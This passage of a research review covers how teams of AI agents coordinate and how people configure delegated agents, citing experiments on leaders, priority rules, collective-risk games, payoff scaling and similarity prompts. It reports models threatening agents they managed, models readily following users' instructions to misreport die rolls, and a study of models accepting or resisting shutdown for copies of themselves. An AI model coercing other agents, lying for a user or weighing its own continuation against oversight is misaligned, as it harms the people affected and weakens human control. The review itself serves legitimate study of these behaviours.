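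In the merge queue, when two changes both got in, teams put the more valuable one first only 19–49% of the time, compared with 97–100% for the single agent.

The clinic teams were often too hesitant to move a routine patient to make room for an urgent one, though their instructions allowed it. When Opus 5 agents missed a deadline, they had usually booked the urgent patient for a later day instead. Sonnet 5 agents tended to suggest alternatives such as a waiting list or self-care. For Opus 5, missing information was only part of the problem. In 80% of the cases where the facts about a patient came in over several calls and the Opus 5 team missed the deadline, at least one agent had all those facts by the end.

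Messaging helped with some tasks but not all. Without it, the computing teams achieved only 7% of the best value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5, and teams placing group orders rarely honoured the special request. But Opus 5's clinic teams succeeded 81% of the time without messages, compared with 69.5% in matching runs with messages. Clinic agents could still pass on what they knew through shared patient notes.

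### Which changes helped where

#### A leader and stated priorities

For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the leader could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. Every version with a leader beat the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points of the best possible value. When the leader was also told to rank jobs strictly by value per unit of resource, teams of four and eight beat the single agent.

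This result can't be credited to leadership alone, because even the leader without the ranking instruction was told to put the budget where it did the most good and not to divide it equally. The single agent was told only to do its best for everyone, so it might have improved with the same guidance. Technical failures also removed many runs, including 121 of 200 for Sonnet 5 in groups of four with the ranking instruction and a leader in sole control. The ranking instruction also disadvantages some users, since it tells the leader that giving someone nothing is a normal outcome.

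The merge queue scenarios separate the effects of leadership from those of priorities more clearly. The table shows results from the hardest scenario, where four changes needed 130 minutes on one test machine but only 105 were available.

| Team setting | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No leader or priorities | 65% | 55% |
| Leader without guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Agents know the release manager's priority order, no leader | 97% | 67% |
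| Same, and the owner of the last change must stand down | 83% | 95% |
| Leader and agents know the order | 45% | 67% |
| Same, and the leader drops the last change at once | 95% | 96% |
| *Single agent for everyone, for comparison* | 79% | 79% |

A leader without guidance made things worse. Opus 5 agents needed only the priority order, and adding a leader who also knew the order lowered their result by more than half. Sonnet 5 agents needed both the order and a clear decision about which change to leave out. Without that decision, they may have kept testing a change that could no longer get in, using up time on the only machine. The versions with a priority order had only four or five runs each in this scenario, so differences of 10 or 15 points between them may be chance. The large gains are more convincing. The version with a leader, a priority order and an immediate decision about which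 change to leave out averaged 97% across three scenarios for both models.

This may explain why a chief executive didn't help the game builders. In the shared-budget tasks, a leader helped most when the instructions also specified what mattered and what to give up. Neither the leader nor the agents could easily have worked out the release manager's order, since each user presented their own change as important.

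Whoever appoints a model as leader should also check how it treats the agents under it. In *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management*, a model coordinated other agents as a peer with no stated authority. Four models from developers other than Anthropic made existential threats against the other agents in 89 of 120 conversations, while two Anthropic models did so in one of 60. Paliskara and colleagues tested leaders only in teams of Claude models, so their results may not carry over to models that threaten the agents they manage.

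#### Clearer duties in the clinic

The clinic teams didn't need a leader. The most effective set of instructions told every agent not to send an urgent patient away without a same-day appointment, to act on information about a patient even if it came from someone else, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both teams did better than the single agent, which again didn't have these instructions. The agents were already allowed to move routine patients, so the gain came from requiring what had been optional.

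#### Reading messages before placing an order

For group orders, the researchers reran team runs that had failed to honour the special request. Some reruns succeed by chance even with nothing changed, and the first row of the table shows how many.

| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a leader can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order while the agent placing it has unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
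| Same, plus notes on each item and approval by each person's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Putting a leader in charge of the order made practically no difference, because a leader can also place it before messages have arrived. The platform rule addresses this problem directly and doesn't rely on an agent remembering to check.

The written house rules, which required an agent to ask before changing another person's items, had a smaller effect. In fresh runs, the share of orders that honoured the request rose from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5, still well below the single agent's share. More than 90% of the edits that overrode the request by changing another person's items still came before any message from that person's agent.

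Even a rule that the platform enforces can only ensure that the agent has the message, not that the agent acts on it. In the original runs, teams honoured the request 56–68% of the time when it was in the context of the agent that placed the order, compared with 19–36% when it wasn't.

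## How people set the agents that act for them

Researchers chose the agents' settings in most of the experiments so far, but in everyday use principals choose them or leave the defaults in place. A principal who sets an agent in advance commits before seeing what anyone else does, and has to think about many possible situations instead of only the one that has come up. Once the agent starts, the principal can't react, and so can't retaliate in anger against a free-rider, but also can't top up a shared fund that is about to fall short.

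### Delegating when the whole group is at risk

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) used the game that Huynh and colleagues later gave to language models. Six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to put a total of 120 into a pool. In this study, groups that fell short had a 90% chance of losing what they had left.

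Some participants, mostly university students in Brussels, played directly. Others picked one of five simple programs to play for them. Three gave a fixed amount every round (0, 2 or 4). One gave only when the other five players had put in a total of 10 or less in the previous round, and another only when they had put in 10 or more. The programs were identified by letters, so none was labelled on screen as fair or selfish. Another group programmed their own agents by setting a first contribution, a threshold, and what to give when the others' total was above, at or below that threshold.

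| Who made the contributions | Groups | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People, round by round | 12 | 67% |
| Agents that people picked | 15 | 87% |
| Agents that people programmed | 8 | 88% |
| Three people and three programmed agents | 16 | 69% |

The improvement from delegation is promising but uncertain. In total, 20 of the 23 groups that delegated succeeded, compared with 8 of the 12 that played directly. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five, and the direct players also came from an earlier experiment.

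Of the 48 people who programmed an agent, 41% chose a compensating agent, which gives more when the others give less. Another 31% had their agent always give 2, and only 8% programmed a free-rider, which never gives anything.

Payoffs were more unequal in the groups with agents. For example, if one agent always gives 4, one always gives 0 and the other four always give 2, the pool reaches exactly 120, but the free-rider's owner keeps 40 and the generous agent's owner keeps nothing. A person playing directly would probably notice the free-rider and give less, which would be fairer but might leave the pool short of 120.

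Most participants who delegated said they would rather play for themselves next time, although those who had programmed an agent were more willing to delegate again than those who had picked one. Trust was also low in the mixed groups. In the five that failed, 80% of the people thought humans had contributed more than the agents, but the agents had contributed very slightly more.

#### Choosing the wrong agent

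A principal may also end up with an agent that doesn't do what they intended. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma*, using a simulated population in which players tend to copy others who earn more. Players acting for themselves could make a mistake in any round. Those programming an agent could get any of its settings wrong, and those choosing a ready-made agent could choose the wrong one. The agents then followed their settings without error.

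Populations that programmed agents succeeded more often than populations that played directly, as long as the probability of a mistake was below about 0.16. For ready-made agents, the limit was about 0.45. When players could choose whether to delegate, delegation was more common than direct play up to a mistake probability of about 0.09 for programmed agents and 0.38 for ready-made ones.

Much of this advantage probably comes from having fewer chances to make a mistake. Six direct players make 60 choices in a game. Six programmers fill in 24 settings, because each agent in the model has four, and six people picking agents make six choices. If each choice goes wrong 1% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in the group is 45% for direct play, 21% for programming and 6% for picking. A group that aims for exactly 120 falls short if even one contribution is missing. But the model uses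 the same error rate for every kind of choice, and a person may well be more likely to misunderstand a line of a program than to press the wrong button in a given round. The limits of 0.16 and 0.45 therefore don't predict when real people should delegate.

#### Right on average, but often wrong

A larger experiment found that people who programmed agents often missed the target. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues recruited 460 people online and put them in groups of four with a target of 80 (*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, 2025). A group that missed it had only a 50% risk of losing everything, so a player could expect to keep 20 whether everyone gave 2 each round or nobody gave anything.

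The agents were more elaborate than in 2022. Users set a first contribution and a list of responses, one for each average amount the others might give. They also set a second list, which took over once the pool reached a level they chose.

In the first game, 37 of the 44 groups that played directly reached the target, compared with 42 of the 71 that delegated. The gap was clearest when players could give any whole number from 0 to 4, with success rates of 91% for groups that played directly and about half for those that delegated. When the options were 0, 2 and 4, the difference was not significant.

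Delegating groups failed because their totals varied widely, not because they gave less overall. With three options, their pools averaged about 92 in the first game and 80 in a surprise second game. But if one group collects 60 and another 100, they average the threshold of 80, yet the first fails and the second gives 20 more than it needs. Direct players could watch the pool and adjust, and many gave a lot early and cut back later. Users of agents had to predict the total, which was hard because nearly 90% of them had set their agents to respond to what the others gave.

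After failing the first game, people who used agents reprogrammed them to give more, while people who played directly tended to give less and often failed again. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people who decide in advance are in a "cold" state of mind and feel less betrayed. This is plausible, but only seven of the groups that played directly had failed. People who used agents could also see how others had programmed theirs, so they could tell a badly tuned agent from a deliberate free-rider. This may have mattered more than their state of mind.

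The two experiments differ in group size, risk, the available contributions and the design of the agents, so it is hard to say why delegation seemed to help in only one of them. The higher risk in the 2022 experiment may have made people who played directly react more angrily to free-riders, which would have left more room for delegation to help.

### Fairness when deciding in advance

Planning for every case could also make people fairer, because it leads them to look for a rule they can apply consistently. *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) tested this with bargaining games, including the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other player rejects the offer. People behaved more fairly when they programmed an agent to play for them than when they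 played directly.

Programming an agent may not be what makes people fairer. According to Fernández Domingos and colleagues, related experiments found the same rise in fairness when people stated in advance what they would do in each case, with no mention of an agent. Other research found that stating choices in advance made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma. In some earlier negotiation studies, people programmed agents to be more demanding than they were themselves.

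People also treated others less fairly when an agent represented the other person. If both sides use agents, the two effects work against each other. A principal who would otherwise program a fair agent may program a less fair one after learning that it will deal only with other agents.

The same team also studied a driving scenario in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019). In the first experiment, as described in Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, 96 people played a four-person prisoner's dilemma about whether to turn on the air conditioner when their car stopped. Half chose in the moment and half programmed the car beforehand. Across the experiments, people cooperated more when they programmed the car, apparently because they were thinking less about the immediate reward for being selfish. *The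 Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also reports more cooperation when people program a vehicle in advance.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest. The effect on honesty seems to depend a lot on how people give their instructions.

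### How the settings screen affects honesty

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which participants reported the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others instructed a simple program to report for them, using one of three screens. On the first, they chose which number the program should report for each of the six possible rolls. On the second, they trained the program by choosing one of three sets of example reports, which were either honest, sometimes dishonest, or always a six. On the third, they set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

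| How people reported or gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose a set of examples | about 50% |
| Set the dial | about 15% |

The results were similar whether people had to use the program or could choose to. The researchers' explanation is that people find it easier to cheat when they don't have to spell out the lie. Someone who moves a dial towards profit leaves the details to the machine and never has to write an instruction like "if the roll is 2, report 6", whose intent would be hard to deny.

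The layout of the screens may also explain part of the drop. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so someone who chose at random would look honest 14% of the time, about as often as the participants did. Someone who chose at random among the example sets would look honest 33% of the time. A person who would never write down a lie might also see a middle position on the dial as a reasonable compromise. Whichever explanation is right, the design of the screen affected how much dishonesty people asked for, even though it didn't change what they could earn from it.

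The result from the rule-based screen also counts against the idea that planning ahead strengthens social norms. People using that screen had to decide about every possible roll in advance, yet they were less honest than people who reported rolls as they came. Perhaps norms of fairness come to mind more easily in the ultimatum game, where another player receives the unfair offer, than in a task where the researchers pay for the lie.

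Köbis and colleagues then let people write instructions in their own words, as most users of language models do. About a quarter of participants said they had asked for some cheating, a share similar to that with the rule-based screen. When an instruction asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%, while most people who received such instructions refused. These models are old, so newer ones may comply at different rates.

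Extra text reduced the models' compliance, but how much depended on its wording and position. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, added automatically to the end of the user's message, worked best. A general reminder about honesty in the system prompt worked well only for GPT-4. An operator who relies on a general statement of values as a default may therefore get little protection.

After trying both doing the task themselves and delegating it, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future. Köbis and colleagues suggest making this the default, so that people delegate only if they actively choose to.

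### Choosing settings is also a game

How well a principal's settings work depends on what other principals choose. Take Nadia and Viktor's prisoner's dilemma, which pays each of them 3 if both agents hold back and 1 if both take more, or 5 and 0 if only one agent takes more. Suppose that agents come with a default of always holding back, and that Nadia's agent will meet the agent of a random other user. If a share *k* of the other users keep the default and the rest switch to always taking more, keeping it earns Nadia 3*k* on average. Switching earns her

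5*k* + (1 − *k*) = 1 + 4*k*,

which is 1 + *k* more. She therefore gains by switching whatever the others do, and she gains the most when everyone else keeps the cooperative default.

A default that reciprocates is harder to exploit. Suppose instead that agents play ten rounds and by default hold back in the first round, then copy the other agent's last move. The table shows the total payoffs, with Nadia's first.

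| | Viktor keeps the default | Viktor switches to always taking more |
|---|---|---|
| **Nadia keeps the default** | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| **Nadia switches to always taking more** | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

The choice of settings is now a stag hunt. If Viktor keeps the default, Nadia loses 16 by switching, and if he has switched, she gains only 1 by switching too. Keeping the default is better for her as long as she thinks there is more than a 1 in 17 chance, or about 6%, that he will keep his. This result depends on the number of rounds. If Viktor keeps the default, switching earns her 5 instead of 3 in a single round, makes no difference to her total over two rounds, and leaves her worse off over three or more.

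Nadia can still earn 32 instead of 30 with a subtler change, by having her agent reciprocate for nine rounds and take more in the tenth. Viktor has the same incentive, and if each expects the other to do this, both have reason to take more in the ninth round too, and so on back to the first. A platform could make this harder by not announcing the number of rounds. Safe Pareto improvements avoid the problem by making each principal's instructions visible and binding.

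#### Misleading your own agent

Users can often get better results for themselves by giving their own agents false information. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) analyses this in a setting where each user tells an agent what they want, and the agents then play one another over many rounds. The agents learn until, looking back, they could not have done much better by sticking to any single action.

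In one example, two firms sell the same product, and the price is 1 minus the total quantity they produce. Making a unit costs each firm 1/2. If both firms tell their agents the true cost, each agent learns to produce 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36. If the first firm instead tells its agent that a unit costs only 2/5, that agent produces more, which lowers the price, and the other firm's agent learns to produce less. The first firm gains more from its rival's lower output than it loses from overproducing. Its agent would never have found this strategy with the true cost, because the agent only responds to its rival's behaviour and doesn't try to influence that behaviour.

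The table gives each firm's profit as a percentage of what it earns when both are honest, with the first firm's profit first.

| | Second firm honest | Second firm reports 2/5 |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm honest** | 100, 100 | 64, 112 |
| **First firm reports 2/5** | 112, 64 | 72, 72 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between the users. Each does better by misreporting, whatever the other does, but when both misreport, each earns 28% less than if both had been honest. When firms can report any cost, 2/5 is also the report at which neither gains by changing alone. Their customers benefit because the price falls from 0.67 to 0.60.

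In other games, misreporting can help both users. Kolumbus and Nisan describe one in which a player has an option that pays more whatever the other player does. That player earns 2 when both users report honestly. If the player's user exaggerates the value of the lower-paying option, their agent plays it more often, and the other agent adapts. With the best false reports, both users do better than with honesty, getting close to 3 and 4. The false report works like a commitment, since it makes the agent do something that a self-interested player could not credibly promise to do.

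In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so people who bid for themselves do best by honestly bidding what the item is worth to them. In a companion paper, Kolumbus and Nisan found that people who bid through learning agents can instead gain by giving their agents a false value.

These results apply to agents that learn from many rounds of play, such as automated ad bidders. A language model that negotiates once from a written prompt may not adapt to its rival in this way, so researchers need to test whether its principal can gain an advantage through the prompt.

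### Instructions and models in a real market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test in which Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees in December 2025 about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Their answers became the system prompts for agents that listed goods, haggled and closed deals on Slack without checking back with the employees. Each employee had $100 to spend.

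Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods, and employees exchanged the goods sold in one of these runs. In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The table compares the effects of having the larger model and of telling an agent to negotiate aggressively.

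| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points (not significant) | +5.2 points (not significant) |
| Price when selling | +$2.68 | about +$1, allowing for the asking price (not significant) |
| Price when buying | −$2.45 | +$0.56 (not significant) |

The median price was only $12, so the larger model made a considerable difference. Users of the larger model also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions.

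The evidence about instructions is weaker than the evidence about models. Anthropic assigned the models at random and could compare the same person's results with each one, but people chose their own instructions, so aggressive users may have differed from the rest in other ways. The estimates for instructions are also less precise. The estimated effects on the chance of a sale are almost the same in size, and neither is statistically significant.

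Aggressive sellers also asked about $26 more for their goods and sold them for about $6 more. Anthropic attributes nearly all of that $6 to the higher asking prices rather than to aggressive instructions. But an asking price is also an instruction from the user. The higher asking prices may have raised the sale prices, or these users may have had more valuable things to sell. Anthropic also notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompts did affect how their agents performed.

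The agents did follow instructions about style. One employee asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout. So an instruction can change how an agent talks without necessarily changing the price it gets.

People didn't seem to notice when they had the weaker model. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents at 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. Someone who can't tell that their agent bargains badly has little reason to replace its default model, and could keep getting worse deals for a long time.

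Upgrading one side's agent also worsens the price for the other side. If both sides use Opus instead of Haiku, the two effects nearly cancel out, and the price rises by only about 23 cents.

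## Changing defaults compared with changing payoffs

A designer who wants agents to take less from a shared resource can start them at a low default or charge them for what they take. The resource game of Montero-Porras and colleagues allows an exact comparison of the two methods, because a default of 11 tokens and a well-chosen charge are meant to produce nearly the same outcome.

### A charge and a default in the same game

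Suppose players pay a charge of *t* for every token. A player who takes *x* while the other three take *Y* then earns *x*(2.3 − *t* − 0.025(*x* + *Y*)), and the best response becomes

*x* = 46 − 20*t* − *Y*/2.

At the equilibrium where all four take the same amount, each takes 18.4 − 8*t*, where *t* is the charge. A charge of 0.8625 therefore lowers the equilibrium amount from 18.4 to the group optimum of 11.5.

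A default of 11 doesn't change this formula. When the other three players keep it, the fourth still gains 8.55 by taking 30 tokens instead. With the charge in place, the fourth player's best choice is 12 tokens, which gains only 0.04.

The table shows the total that four players take, depending on how many keep the default and how many settle into best responses. The group earns the most when the total is 46.

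| Players | Default 11 | Default 11 and charge | Default 23 | Default 23 and charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four keep the default | 44 | 44 | 92 | 92 |
| Two keep it, two calculate | 68.7 | 45.7 | 76.7 | 53.7 |
| All four calculate | 73.6 | 46 | 73.6 | 46 |

The charge has no effect on players who always keep the default, even a bad one, and players who calculate ignore the default. Combining the charge with a default of 11 keeps the total between 44 and 46 for any mix of the two types of player.

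But players gain from the charge only if the designer returns the money. Players who take 11.5 tokens each earn 13.2 but pay 9.9 in charges, which leaves them with 3.3, less than the 8.5 they would have earned with no charge. Splitting the money equally among the four players weakens the charge, because each gets back a quarter of what they pay. The designer would then have to raise the charge to 1.15.

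Changing a default affects only the agents that keep it. Charging for tokens requires someone to count the tokens and collect the money, and it affects only agents that respond to payoffs.

### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

Stating prices in cents instead of euros multiplies every payoff by 100 but doesn't change any best response, so an agent that only maximizes its payoff should play the same way. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*.

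Pairs of agents running the same model took the roles of suspects under interrogation, each trying to keep its own total penalty low. In each round, each agent got a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that agent got no penalty and the other got 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000, and wrote the prompts in five languages. They told every agent either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Each model played 200 games with each multiplier.

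The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points more a model cooperated when the prompt called it cooperative than when the prompt called it selfish.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest | Effect of "cooperative", two smallest scales | Effect of "cooperative", other scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
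| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

All five models changed their behaviour by more than chance would explain. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were larger. The biggest changes came at or below the original scale, with no consistent pattern above it. Because the models often moved in opposite directions, the average across all five varied by only 15 points.

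With tiny penalties, every model unexpectedly cooperated more when the prompt called it selfish, and Qwen and Grok also did so with larger penalties. This could happen if the models misread the penalties as points to win. Cooperating would then seem to earn 10 points instead of 6 if the other agent defects, and 2 instead of 0 if the other agent cooperates, so a selfish agent would cooperate. An agent that wants both to do well would defect, because mutual defection would seem to earn each agent 6 points instead of 2. The Arabic and Chinese prompts could cause this mistake because they list penalties but tell the agent to maximise its reward. Han and colleagues checked that their program scored the game correctly, but they note that this doesn't establish that the models understood it. Some of the measured cooperation may therefore come from this confusion.

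Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, also multiplied the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma by 3 and by 10 and saw no qualitative change in the models' behavior. The models did respond when the researchers made cooperation more valuable relative to what the cooperator gives up.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kundu and colleagues didn't multiply the payoffs by fractions, where Han and colleagues found the largest changes. They also collected only ten answers for each setting, too few to detect a shift of 8 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model in both scaling tests, shifted by only that much in Han and colleagues' larger study. The prompts differed too. Kundu and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points and had it reason before answering, while Han and colleagues' prompts included an interrogation story and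 a persona, neither of which changed when the penalties were scaled.

A charge of 0.86 is the kind of small number that caused trouble. Restating every amount in a smaller unit, so that the charge becomes 86, might avoid this, but a designer should test both versions on the model in question.

### An old model that ignored payoffs

An agent that ignored payoffs altogether would also pass a scaling test, and GPT-4o came close to ignoring them. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) had it play a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. Raising the value of a point from $0.50 to $5,000 did not change its choices. GPT-4o also cooperated as first player 94–100% of the time across six versions of the game, although their different payoffs should have affected its choices. In an earlier experiment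 with the same payoffs, people cooperated as first player 18% of the time when mutual cooperation paid the least and up to 43% when it paid more.

GPT-4o did react in one case, an ultimatum game. It accepted nearly every unequal offer until the split reached 85 to 15. It then accepted only 54% of the time, although rejecting left it with 10 instead of 15.

OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, two small reasoning models, almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Lu and colleagues describe them as sensitive to incentives. But defecting is the second player's best response in all six versions of the game, so in that role a model that defects out of habit would behave the same as one that responds to incentives.

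GPT-4o still cooperated at high rates, largely regardless of the payoffs, even when the researchers prompted it to be self-interested or to balance self-interest against what would happen if everyone acted alike.

Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, had a larger effect. The researchers made two versions of GPT-4o, each trained on 400 examples that varied the payoffs and showed the calculation. One learned to maximise its own expected payoff. The other, which they call moral, learned to give equal weight to its own expected payoff and what it would earn if the other player followed the same strategy.

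As second player, the self-interested version never cooperated, as intended. As first player, it always cooperated, even when its stated beliefs implied an average of about 28 points from cooperating and 50 from defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect this is because cooperation was the right first move in many of the training examples. The training hadn't removed GPT-4o's tendency to cooperate as first player regardless of the payoffs. The moral version was more responsive to payoffs. After the other player cooperated, it cooperated 32% of the time when defecting earned twice as much, and every time in the other five versions of the game.

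Some of the training carried over to a pricing game with two sellers. Under a prompt that stressed competition, the self-interested version charged the equilibrium price, the moral version charged less, and the original GPT-4o charged slightly more. The original's prices varied most with the prompt.

Fine-tuning can therefore make a charge more effective by teaching a model to respond to payoffs. But it also gives the model a new disposition, so a designer who uses it to prepare agents for incentives changes their defaults too.

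### Telling agents how similar they are

Information about another agent can change what an agent expects to get from each option without changing any payoff. Kundu and colleagues told nine models that the other player's decision-making was X% similar to theirs, with X ranging from 0 to 100, and that the other player had the same information. In their one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player got 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one player defected, that player got 3 and the other got 0.

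When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six of the nine models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B) always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but dropped back to zero at higher scores. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated, and GPT-4o gave mixed answers at every score.

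A simple calculation explains much of this. Suppose both players would normally defect, and one considers cooperating instead. If the other would make the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise still defect, cooperating earns 2*b* on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when *b* exceeds one half. At its highest reasoning setting, Gemini switched sharply at about that point.

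The researchers build an equilibrium concept on this idea. At *b* = 0 it matches a Nash equilibrium, and at *b* = 1 it selects the best outcome the players can reach by all acting alike. As in the earlier near-copy argument, an agent's own choice counts as evidence about the other's. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because choosing to cooperate doesn't cause the other player to cooperate. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned as these critics do and defected even at 100%.

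The calculation also predicts how models should respond to a change in payoffs. When the researchers raised the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5 without changing what a player gives up by cooperating, the break-even similarity fell from 50% to 20%. With the larger benefits they tried, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost every time once the similarity score reached 10–30%. Claude also began cooperating at lower scores, but GPT-5.4 mini still didn't cooperate. This is good evidence that some current models respond to the size of a benefit, at least when they have been told to maximise points and have a reason to expect similar choices. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff and rarely about the total payoff.

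Cooperation was less reliable in a three-player public-goods game. Each unit that a player contributed returned half a unit to everyone, so the break-even similarity was still 50%. Gemini cooperated at high rates when similarity was 60% or higher, but DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped cooperating entirely. In the stag hunt, most models chose the stag by default, and a low similarity score made them less likely to do so.

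The prompt's wording changed how some models played. When it gave the percentage by which the players differed, Gemma cooperated only at 0% and Claude always defected, while Gemini's behavior hardly changed. An early version of the prompt said only that the agents were similar, and models interpreted this differently. This may help explain why Long and Teplica found such small and inconsistent effects from telling models that they were playing against themselves.

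#### Where the score comes from

A similarity score should matter only if it reflects how the other agent makes decisions. The researchers told models that the score came from one of ten sources, including a test of moral choices, a difficult academic exam, and random die rolls and coin tosses. Models reacted much the same way to all of them, except that DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised that the random scores meant nothing. Even these two cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random score was 100%.

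Kundu and colleagues then calculated real scores and had the models play one another. When the score measured how often two models gave the same answers on the exam, it was low, and the models gained 2% of what full cooperation would have added over mutual defection. When each model instead judged how similar the other's answers and explanations were to its own way of thinking, the scores were higher and the gain rose to 62%. The models were no more alike than before, so the extra cooperation came from the judges' more generous scoring.

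The study compares its results with those of the methods that Tewolde and colleagues tested, but only roughly, because the two studies used different models. The best version of the similarity score did about as well as contracts, which change the payoffs and were the most effective of those methods. The weakest of the versions in which models judged the similarity themselves ranked between reputation and repeated play.

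### What counts as a payoff for a model

All these experiments assume that points matter to a model. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) point out that nobody knows what models want, if anything. Researchers can pay human participants, but a model playing for credits may only be acting out the scenario or trying to score well on a test.

Even if credits do count, an agent that gives some away may care about the recipient or may expect something in return. Perrault and Wilder propose several ways to tell these motives apart:

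- Change whether cooperation can pay off later, for example by telling the agent that future partners will see its choices. If it becomes more generous, expected returns matter.
- Let it give something that is of little use for other goals, such as a task the recipient prefers. Generosity is then better evidence of concern for the recipient.
- Change the description of the recipient in a way that shouldn't affect the return. If behaviour changes, the likely reason is that the agent cares more about some recipients than others. If it doesn't, the test is uninformative.
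- Change the description in a way that should affect the return. If behaviour stays the same, expected returns probably weren't the reason for it.

They applied these tests in the simulation described earlier, in which an instance shuts down if its credits fall below zero.

| Change | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM 5.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future partners will see its choices | Gave more credits and preferred tasks | Gave more to models unlike itself | Hardly changed |
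| Researchers will average the credits over many runs | Became much less cooperative | Became less cooperative | Favoured copies of itself |

When neither defaults nor payoffs were changed, GPT-5.6 Sol valued another instance's credits as much as its own if the prompt called that instance its "continuation" or its "fork", or said that it had similar goals. It often accepted its own shutdown so that a continuation could receive 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a fork. The two descriptions were otherwise identical, so Perrault and Wilder conclude that the model cares more about recipients that seem closer to itself. The model may instead have taken a continuation to be itself, which would make the gift self-interested. Its generosity towards other recipients seems to have depended mainly on whether it could expect something in return. GLM behaved similarly, although it also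 showed some concern about shutting down any of the other models.

Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every other model's credits as highly as its own, took tasks it liked less to spare others, and accepted shutdown to keep another model running. The main exception was a model that spent spare credits on video games; Fable was more willing to let that model be shut down. Fable's generosity hardly depended on whether others would find out, so expecting something in return doesn't explain most of it.

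The models' explanations only partly accounted for their choices. In several settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning summaries barely mentioned the motive its behaviour suggested. Perrault and Wilder don't expect the results to predict behaviour in other settings, because small changes in framing can change what current models do. They think the methods will become more useful as developers train agents with more stable dispositions.

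A designer who misjudges what agents value can set the wrong charge. If four agents in the resource game value one another's earnings as much as their own, as Fable did with credits, they would take the optimal 46 tokens without a charge. Adding the charge of 0.86 would reduce this to about 29 if they regard the charge as money lost to the group, and each would earn 11.4 before the charge instead of 13.2.

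### The case for incentives

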